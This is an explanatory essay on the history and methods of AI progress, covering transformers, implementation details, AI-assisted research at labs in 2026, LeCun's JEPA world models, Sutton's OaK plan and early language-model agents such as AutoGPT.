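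A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the safe step size differs between them and changes during training. Developers therefore use methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. They also rescale the signals between layers, limit unusually large updates and begin with very small steps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that scaling up a transformer with plain gradient descent proved nearly impossible once each update used more than 128 examples. The paper also mentions later work in which plain gradient descent, with the right settings, performed nearly as well as Adam, so the obstacle may have been finding those settings.

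### The transformer

Until 2017, most networks for language were recurrent. They read one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In a 1,000-word text, information from the first word had to persist through 999 updates of that summary to affect how the network processed the last word. The computer also couldn't start on a word until it had finished the previous one, which made poor use of chips built to do many calculations at once.

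A transformer lets each word draw directly on the others, through an operation called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For every word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In the sentence where somebody puts a heavy book on a table "and it broke", the query for "it" might match the key for "table" best. Training determines how the network computes the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes rules about which objects break others.

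An easily overlooked detail of this short formula is the division by √d, where d is the length of the queries and keys. If d is 64, the scores typically vary by about 8 before the division and by about 1 after it. A word whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight, while one whose score is 1 higher gets 2.7 times. The transformer's inventors suspected that such extreme weights would leave almost no slope for training to follow.

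Attention needs a lot of computing on long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. But the transformer made much better use of computing overall. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of both types, a good recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

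### Details that decided the results

Researchers often credit a method's success to the idea in its paper's title. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* for two reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO. Both train a network to choose actions, and both try to keep each update small because data collected under the old behaviour may be a poor guide to very different behaviour. TRPO limits the average change directly, while PPO uses "clipping", which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely than it was before. Most people thought clipping was why PPO worked better than TRPO.

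But the standard PPO program also contained nine details that its paper mentioned briefly or not at all. It divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, for example, set the initial weights in a particular way and sometimes reduced the step size over time. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without such details on three simulated robots:

| Algorithm | Two-legged walker | One-legged hopper | Humanoid |
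|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Adding the details raised the average reward in all six comparisons, by between 132 and 557 points. Switching from TRPO to PPO lowered it in two of the six and never raised it by more than 242. A version of PPO with the details but no clipping also beat one with clipping but no details on all three robots. Three simulated robots are a narrow test, and the researchers were able to try every combination of only four of the nine details. Still, someone who implemented PPO from its main idea alone would have got a noticeably worse program and might have blamed the idea.

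In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed improvements to the transformer in one code library and trained them under the same conditions. Most didn't help. Those that did tended to be minor changes, to make the network larger or slower, or to come from the library used for the tests. This last group suggests that some improvements depend on unstated features of the surrounding code. To check their versions, the team sent them to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

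Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified network). In models with 1.2 billion weights, only two of the changes gave an improvement clearly larger than chance. One of these, which moved a rescaling step, showed no sign of trouble at that size but failed in models with 3 billion weights. Training broke down after roughly 3,000 steps in all three runs, each started with different random numbers. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each change, so some of the failures might be fixable.

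A few of the changes in these studies mattered a great deal, but most made little difference. Researchers generally can't tell which changes will matter without running the experiment, so a design document written in advance could not have listed the ones that did.

Large training runs add problems unrelated to the method. Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and logged 466 interruptions over 54 days in 2024. It had planned 47, for maintenance and similar work. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta traced most to faulty hardware. If unplanned interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a laboratory with a single eight-chip machine would have one about every nine months and could restart the program by hand. Meta needed software that saved progress often, located the faulty part and resumed training. With this software, the chips spent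 over 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

### A few large changes or many small ones

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible, measuring each by how much computing it saves. A new method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the computing has a gain of 10.

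In small networks, most individual changes had a gain of less than 2, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a network with all the changes had a gain of only 7.9. Two changes had gains that grew with the amount of computing. One was the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. The other was the discovery, which DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla, that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, these two changes had gains of 352 and 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,400. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

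This is a long extrapolation, since the biggest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The measure also favours big ideas in one respect, because it compares training runs that succeed. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes barely improve efficiency but make training more reliable. Such a change is worth far more than its measured gain if the run would otherwise fail.

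In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections from each of those years. Newer text gave a gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. The models were small and were judged on fairly easy questions, and the period starts after the invention of the transformer. Better text collections come from many unglamorous decisions about which pages to gather, how to extract the writing from them and what to throw away.

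One change in architecture seems to have mattered more than all the later ones, but it depended on years of work on training methods, chips and data. The change would also have been easy to underrate. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change whose gain grows with scale may look modest in a small experiment, so researchers have to spend heavily before they can recognise it.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

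Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that, over seventy years of AI research, methods that could use ever more computing eventually beat programs built around researchers' own understanding of a subject. Researchers repeatedly built in such knowledge because it helped in the short run and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off. The methods that won were search and learning, and Sutton gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things, instead of building in what people have already discovered. If he is right, projects like Cyc were always likely to fall behind.

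Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere, using image recognition, one of Sutton's own examples. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. People designed it this way because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The design also needs far fewer weights, since a three-by-three filter takes nine, whereas connecting every point of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an equally large layer takes 100 million. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and assemble its training data. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all of this work, along with the cost of the computing and the huge number of examples that networks need and children don't.

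A team at Google tested part of this disagreement in 2020 with a transformer for images that lacked most of the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after training on 300 million images. Enough data could evidently replace those human-designed assumptions, as Sutton would expect. But people still had to design the transformer, collect the 300 million images and divide them into patches, which is the sort of work Brooks had in mind.

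Sutton's and Brooks's positions are more compatible than the titles of their essays suggest, because Sutton is advising people on what to design and Brooks is complaining about how much design work remains. Sutton better explains why Cyc lost to language models. Brooks explains why the winning method took sixty years, even though its central idea can be stated briefly.

### What the filled-in idea can do in 2026

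By late 2026, neural networks could do most of what the Navy had expected of the perceptron's descendants. Language models talk, write and interpret pictures, and other networks control walking robots. There is still no agreed test for whether any of them is conscious. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results, the success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

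Much of this ability comes from a single exact objective. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. His measure of progress is the loss, which for N pieces of text that the model hasn't seen before is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct next piece)

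where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a response titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and use their knowledge. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows how much that stage can add with the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of training in which Engstrom and colleagues found small details to be so important.

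### AI systems that do the engineering

If so much of the work consists of trying details, AI systems might do it themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26 per cent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

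A share of the work measures input, so it doesn't show how much faster results arrive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to examine this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

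A change in training methods could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. That speedup coincided with the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic may have made the same change in training a year later.

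Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

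The speed of the change is consistent with AI finding better training methods, but in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw argues that ordinary human research could explain most of it. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it succeeded, two years of accumulated improvements and unused computing power would have taken effect within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. The loss figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because the loss would drop suddenly under either one.

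### Cheaper labour or new methods

AI has clearly reduced the cost of labour, one of the three things that a design can lack. How much this speeds up a whole project depends on the parts that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 25 on review and decisions. If agents do the other work ten times faster, the project takes 32.5 days, about three times as fast. Even instant agents couldn't make it more than four times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments also need chips, and finishing the code sooner doesn't supply more of them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied closer to forty times.

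The evidence that AI can also supply missing methods is weaker but growing. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice held up 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. An exact objective helps because an agent can change a training program, measure the loss and keep whatever lowers it. However, METR (2026) cautioned in July that agents might solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

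A measurable objective can also mislead an agent. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, replacing the softmax in the attention formula with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average score on a set of tests by 16 percentage points. An agent that tests thousands of ideas on small models could also make the opposite mistake and discard an architecture as important as the transformer because its advantage appears only at a larger scale. Faster coding doesn't remove this problem, though cheaper large experiments would.

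Supplying missing specifications is harder to automate. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. For a neural network, researchers can at least start from a loss that everyone can calculate. A coding agent could now produce a dozen candidate programs for the George Mason team's "meta-schema" in an afternoon, but somebody would have to decide which generalisations are correct before choosing between them.

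## Designs that wait for a learning method

Designers can leave much of a component unspecified if they have a reliable way to train it. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton each applied this principle to a design for a general intelligence in which nearly every part learns from experience. They published their plans within a few months of each other in 2022, and both still think language models lack something essential. Both plans named parts that nobody knew how to train, so readers can check which of them researchers have since supplied.

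### LeCun's six modules

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The agent he proposes would learn a world model mainly by watching, as he thinks babies do, and use it to plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the paper, acknowledges that the outline "regroups ideas" from cognitive science, optimal control and other fields. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on learned world models since 1990, thinks LeCun gave earlier researchers too little credit. ZDNET published part of their quarrel in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*.

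The agent's perception module estimates the state of the world, and its actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where those actions would lead, and the cost module rates how bad the outcome would be with a single number. The actor changes the sequence to lower this cost and carries out only the first action before the cycle repeats. Control engineers have long worked this way, but they usually write the world model themselves as equations. LeCun also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. If the model predicts that a hand will stop to the left of a cup, this calculation shows which way to adjust the movement before the hand moves.

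In 2022 some of the modules were much closer to a working method than others:

| Module | Job | Method in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimate the current state | Training methods available |
| World model | Fill in missing information and predict what comes next | A candidate, joint-embedding prediction |
| Cost | Score outcomes | One part fixed by hand; a candidate for the trained part, the "critic", which predicts later costs |
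| Actor | Find actions with a low cost | Optimisation methods available |
| Short-term memory | Store states and their costs | Candidate storage formats; its use left open |
| Configurator | Set up the other modules for each task | Left open |

The configurator is the largest gap. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes it in one sentence of its overview of the design, as the module that lets the system switch tasks by configuring all the other modules. Meta AI listed how to build it and how to train it as unsolved problems, and LeCun's paper left open how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals.

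To make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, the configurator would have to direct perception towards anything that might be a kettle, penalize an empty kettle, and work out that finding water comes before heating it. People did this kind of work for the General Problem Solver when they wrote its table of differences. A module that could do it for any task would solve much of the problem of general intelligence by itself, but if the module had an arbitrary name like G0034 instead of "configurator", nobody could guess how it would do this.

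### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun spent years trying to train networks to predict video, which is difficult because the same video can continue in many ways. If a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, or grey, and a whole picture predicted this way is blurry. A language model avoids this averaging by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. But even a picture of 32 by 32 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is too many to list a probability for each.

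His answer is to predict only what is predictable. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview, he compares this to the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores the position of every molecule. A driver likewise needs to predict the other cars but not the leaves on the trees. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns both the present and the future into lists of numbers, called representations, and compares those:

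loss = ‖Pred(Enc(x), z) − Enc(y)‖²

Here x might be the start of a video and y the next few seconds. The encoder, Enc, produces a representation of each, and the predictor, Pred, is trained to predict y's representation from x's. The optional variable z stands for whatever x doesn't determine, such as which way a car will turn. The encoder and predictor are trained together, so the encoder can learn to omit the leaves from its representations.

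The encoder can also learn to discard all the information in a video. Suppose Enc outputs the same list c for every video, and Pred outputs c as well. The loss is then ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible, although the output is the same for a kitchen as for a motorway. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way because its targets come from the real video, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

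### Four remedies for collapse

Contrastive methods also show the network mismatched pairs and penalise it if the two representations in a pair are close, so a network that gives the same output for every input scores badly. But long lists of numbers can differ in a great many ways, and Meta AI considered it impractical to supply enough mismatched examples to cover them.

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, penalises the symptoms of collapse directly. The loss goes up if any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of examples. This stops the encoder from giving every example the same representation, but the encoder could still repeat one useful number throughout the representation. VICReg therefore also penalises numbers that rise and fall together. Developers have to decide how much weight to give each penalty, and the best choice can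 depend on the data.

Later JEPAs mostly used two copies of the encoder. Training changes one copy, the student, to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher ← m · teacher + (1 − m) · student

with m close to 1, such as 0.996. The training signal never passes through the teacher, so the pair can't simply agree to meet at a constant. But the constant would still have a loss of zero. Training just doesn't usually end up there, and researchers could explain why only for simplified networks.

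*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaced these arrangements with a target for the shape of the representations. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that when the future use of the representations is unknown, the worst-case error is lowest if they form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest in the middle and spreads equally in every direction. A method called SIGReg pushes them towards this shape. It projects the cloud onto many random lines and checks whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails this check because it puts all the points in one place on every line. The core of the program takes fewer than 50 lines of code, and Balestriero and LeCun tried it on more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion weights.

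A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg doesn't reach its target, a round Gaussian cloud, in practice. In such a cloud, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction. The prediction part of LeJEPA's loss links the two, so the two halves of the loss conflict. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls the distances and directions separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

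LeJEPA had therefore been working well without doing what its theory called for. Researchers now have several usable ways to prevent collapse, and this part of LeCun's design has gone from a candidate to a method that others can copy and improve. Most of the evidence, though, comes from recognising still pictures, which involves no actions or plans. In March 2026, Lucas Maes and colleagues took a step towards planning with LeWorldModel, which uses LeJEPA's type of target. It has about 15 million weights, learns from images and actions within hours on a single graphics chip, and can plan in simple simulated tasks.

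### What V-JEPA 2 did with a robot arm

The most informative test of the approach on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta. They first trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and training the network to predict the representations of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, together with the arm's movements. This predictor estimates how a given arm movement will change the scene's representation.

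To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a picture of the result. The program looks for actions a that make the predicted representation as close as possible to that of the picture:

minimise ‖Pred(Enc(now), a) − Enc(goal picture)‖

The system tries 800 random movements, concentrates the next 800 around the best of them and repeats this for ten rounds. Choosing one movement took about 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a video-generating world model from Nvidia, the choice took four minutes, even though Cosmos tried only a tenth as many movements.

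Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. For comparison they used Octo, a network that chooses movements directly, without predicting their results:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
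| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data. But the researchers had to try camera positions by hand until one worked, because the network has to infer from the picture which way the arm's controls will move it. Predictions also get worse the further ahead they go, so the robot planned one movement at a time. For picking up and placing an object, people supplied a series of pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place.

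Those pictures took the place of the configurator. The system had perception, a single-level world model and a search procedure as its actor. Its cost function was just the distance to a picture, and it had no critic. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 revision, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. That strengthens the existing parts, but the other modules are still missing. The hierarchy of world models that LeCun wants for longer plans is also missing at this scale. He told Manyika that higher levels should ignore more detail and predict further ahead, and that "deciding which level to use for each problem is a different story".

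### AMI Labs and its competitors

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and then started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to pursue world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts its first funding round at a reported one billion dollars. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. That brittleness is consistent with V-JEPA 2's trouble with camera positions.

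AMI Labs has revealed little about what it is building. At a conference in September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world model companies don't know exactly what the companies are planning, and suggests that the companies are trying not to attract competitors. That is a common reason for secrecy and doesn't mean the research is going badly. But outsiders can't tell whether AMI Labs has a configurator or has decided that it doesn't need one.

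World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, also uses the term "world model" but takes a different approach. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates pictures, three-dimensional scenes and up to a minute of video. It predicts full visual detail, which LeCun thinks is the wrong objective. Atlas and similar models avoid the grey blur by generating one possible future at a time instead of averaging them all, so his objection is now less about whether they can produce sharp video and more about whether doing so is a good way to learn to act. Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI", as ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports. LeCun uses it to mean a model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. A model that renders a convincing kitchen from any angle may still be bad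 at predicting how hard to grip a wet glass.

### Sutton's Alberta Plan and OaK

Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* in August 2022. It starts from the four components of Sutton's common model and sets out twelve steps for making them work together. In the early steps, an agent learns from a continuous stream of data, first using features people supply and then features it finds itself. Later steps add prediction, control and planning, and the eleventh is a complete agent called OaK, short for "options and knowledge".

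The agent never stops learning. Current language models learn in a training phase, after which their weights stay fixed while people use them. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed reject this approach because of what they call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it, and has to keep updating its approximation for the part of the world it is in.

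Sutton described OaK more fully in a 2025 lecture. Its central idea is a way for the agent to invent its own subproblems. Take a robot that moves around an office building:

1. It constructs a feature, such as a combination of sensor readings that is high in doorways.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of reaching a state where this feature is high.
3. It learns an "option", which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here, that means going to the nearest doorway and stopping there.
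4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating the whole trip to the doorway as one step.

An earlier paper by Sutton and colleagues gives an exact objective for such a subproblem. In simplified form, the option should maximise

r₁ + … + r_τ + V(s_τ) + κ · f(s_τ)

where τ is the moment it stops, V is the estimated value of the state it stops in, f is the strength of the feature there, and κ is the size of the bonus. Because the ordinary rewards r still count, the robot won't learn to reach doorways by driving down the stairs. In small grid worlds, options learned this way were more useful for planning than options that simply took the shortest route to the feature.

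Like good subgoals, options shorten a search. A robot that makes ten decisions a second, each between two choices, has about 10⁹⁰³ possible sequences for a five-minute trip. If the trip instead consists of ten options, with five to choose from each time, there are about ten million possible sequences.

OaK therefore explains where subgoals come from more definitely than LeCun's paper does, but its explanation depends on having good features. A robot with a camera could construct billions of features worth reaching, such as a doorway, and billions that aren't, such as a particular shade of carpet. Sutton proposes generating many features, keeping those that prove useful for prediction and planning, and discarding the rest, but he has no tested procedure for doing this in a large network. Most of the remaining steps have algorithms that work at small scale, provided the network can keep learning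 for as long as the agent runs.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Ordinary deep networks often become worse at learning new tasks as training continues. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. In one experiment, a network had to learn to distinguish two categories of ImageNet pictures, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. Each task had 1,200 small training pictures and a new output layer. The tasks didn't get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the current one. With standard backpropagation, in one setting, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no middle layers.

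The same pattern appeared in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with PPO while the friction of the ground changed every two million steps. The robot adapted at first but later became much worse at walking.

Part of the explanation is that some units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes its weights so far that this happens for every example, the slope is also zero, so backpropagation can't correct them. The remaining weights also tended to grow, which slows learning, and the units became more alike. New networks start with small, varied weights, and ordinary training gradually removes this advantage.

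The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of it. For each unit, the program tracks a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |outgoing weights|

as a measure of its usefulness. Every so often it takes one of the least useful units, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output. It then protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to learn something. In one of the experiments, this replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks. Simpler measures that keep the weights small also helped, though usually less.

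This is strong evidence for both the problem and the solution in networks of modest size. It doesn't show that continual backpropagation solves the better-known problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns new things by overwriting old ones, because the ImageNet experiment never returned to an earlier pair of categories. The method could even make forgetting worse, since it may replace a unit that was essential for an earlier task but looks useless for the current one. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood have proposed a related method that protects useful weights and disturbs the others, but it also measures usefulness from recent data.

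Sutton is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, which aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Nvidia's B200 chip holds up to 192 gigabytes and draws about 1,000 watts. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each would take six of these chips, which at full power would draw about 300 times Oak Lab's target. The published evidence for the plan comes from the university research, at a far smaller scale, and the interview describes the company's aims rather than a working OaK agent.

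### Whether language models need these parts

LeCun often compares the data used to train language models with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model is typically trained on about the same amount of text, 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

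The comparison shows that video is a plentiful source of data, but not that a lack of video limits machines. V-JEPA 2 had about 60 times as many hours of video as the child, but grasped a box only one time in four. Children choose what to look at and handle what they see, which may matter more than the amount of data.

There is also evidence that predicting symbols can produce a world model without anybody designing one. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to move a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. But such models can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It almost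 always gave valid turns, yet the street map implied by its directions included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed one per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

LeCun's argument about planning has weakened. He told Manyika that a "pure" language model doesn't search for an answer, but agreed that systems that generate many candidates and select the best do perform a form of search. The leading systems of 2026 write long proofs and programs that require planning, and few of them are pure in this sense. His case is stronger for the physical world. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to the Associated Press that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. Doing so involves geometry, movement and contact. Even there, LeCun's approach has competition from robots built on language models. In 2025 the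 company Physical Intelligence showed robots running its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. π0.5 was trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2 and didn't plan by comparing predicted futures.

A fair test would train a JEPA-based robot and one built on a language model with the same amount of robot data, then give each a request such as "make tea" in an unfamiliar kitchen. It would be good evidence for LeCun's view if the JEPA-based robot did better without being given pictures of the intermediate steps, particularly if it failed once its world model was removed. If the other robot did as well and kept improving with more data, a separate world model would look like one option among several. The same would be true if a language model were the best way to choose subgoals for a JEPA, because the technology LeCun wanted to replace would then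 be serving as the configurator in his design.

Sutton objects that language models learn from what people wrote and then stop learning. He estimates that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed consider synthetic data, which developers use to get around the shortage of human text, "a big mistake". One finding that supports him is that too much initial training can make a model harder to change. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that a small language model trained on 3 trillion pieces of text did over 2 per cent worse after instruction training than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion. But developers can work around fixed weights by releasing new models frequently and by giving existing ones notes and documents to read. This may be enough for many office jobs, but it is less likely to be enough for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as handling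 an unfamiliar tool.

An experiment on this could run for months and compare two agents with the same computing budget. One would keep updating its weights as it worked, and the other would keep its weights fixed but write and consult its own notes. The work would have to change over time, and the researchers would also retest old tasks, which the ImageNet experiment didn't do. Sutton would be right about continual learning if the first agent pulled steadily ahead without forgetting old tasks. To support OaK as a whole, that agent would also have to find its own subproblems and plan better with them than with a list written by people. If the agent with notes kept up, continual learning would still save memory and reading time, but it would no longer look like a missing part of intelligence.

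## Language-model agents: a shared cycle with different details

Agents that keep their weights fixed and rely on written notes are already widely used, and nearly all repeat the same cycle. The harness gathers text about the task and the work so far and gives it to a language model. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. The harness carries out the action with a tool and adds the result to the text, so the model can check whether the action worked. Many harnesses also save information for later. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

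In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues described a simple version of this cycle called ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought before each action. A programmer can write such a loop in a few dozen lines of code, but for the first year or so, agents built this way rarely made much progress on a task.

### Why early agents went in circles

AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the cycle famous. The user entered a role and a few goals. At each step GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, returned its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command in a fixed format, and the program ran the command. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released soon afterwards, kept a list of tasks. It used separate calls to the model to do the first task, propose new ones and reorder the list.

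Both programs could do short jobs, but on longer ones they often repeated steps or went off topic. BabyAGI had no rule that made its task list shrink. If every finished task leads to two new ones, a list that starts with one task has 101 after 100 steps.

The models could also process very little text at once. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 6,000 English words. If each step added 800 tokens, ten steps would nearly fill this space, and the program would then have to drop the earliest steps. AutoGPT could save notes and look them up by meaning, but a note about a failed search helped only if the program retrieved it before the next search. Otherwise the model received much the same text as before and was likely to choose the same search again.

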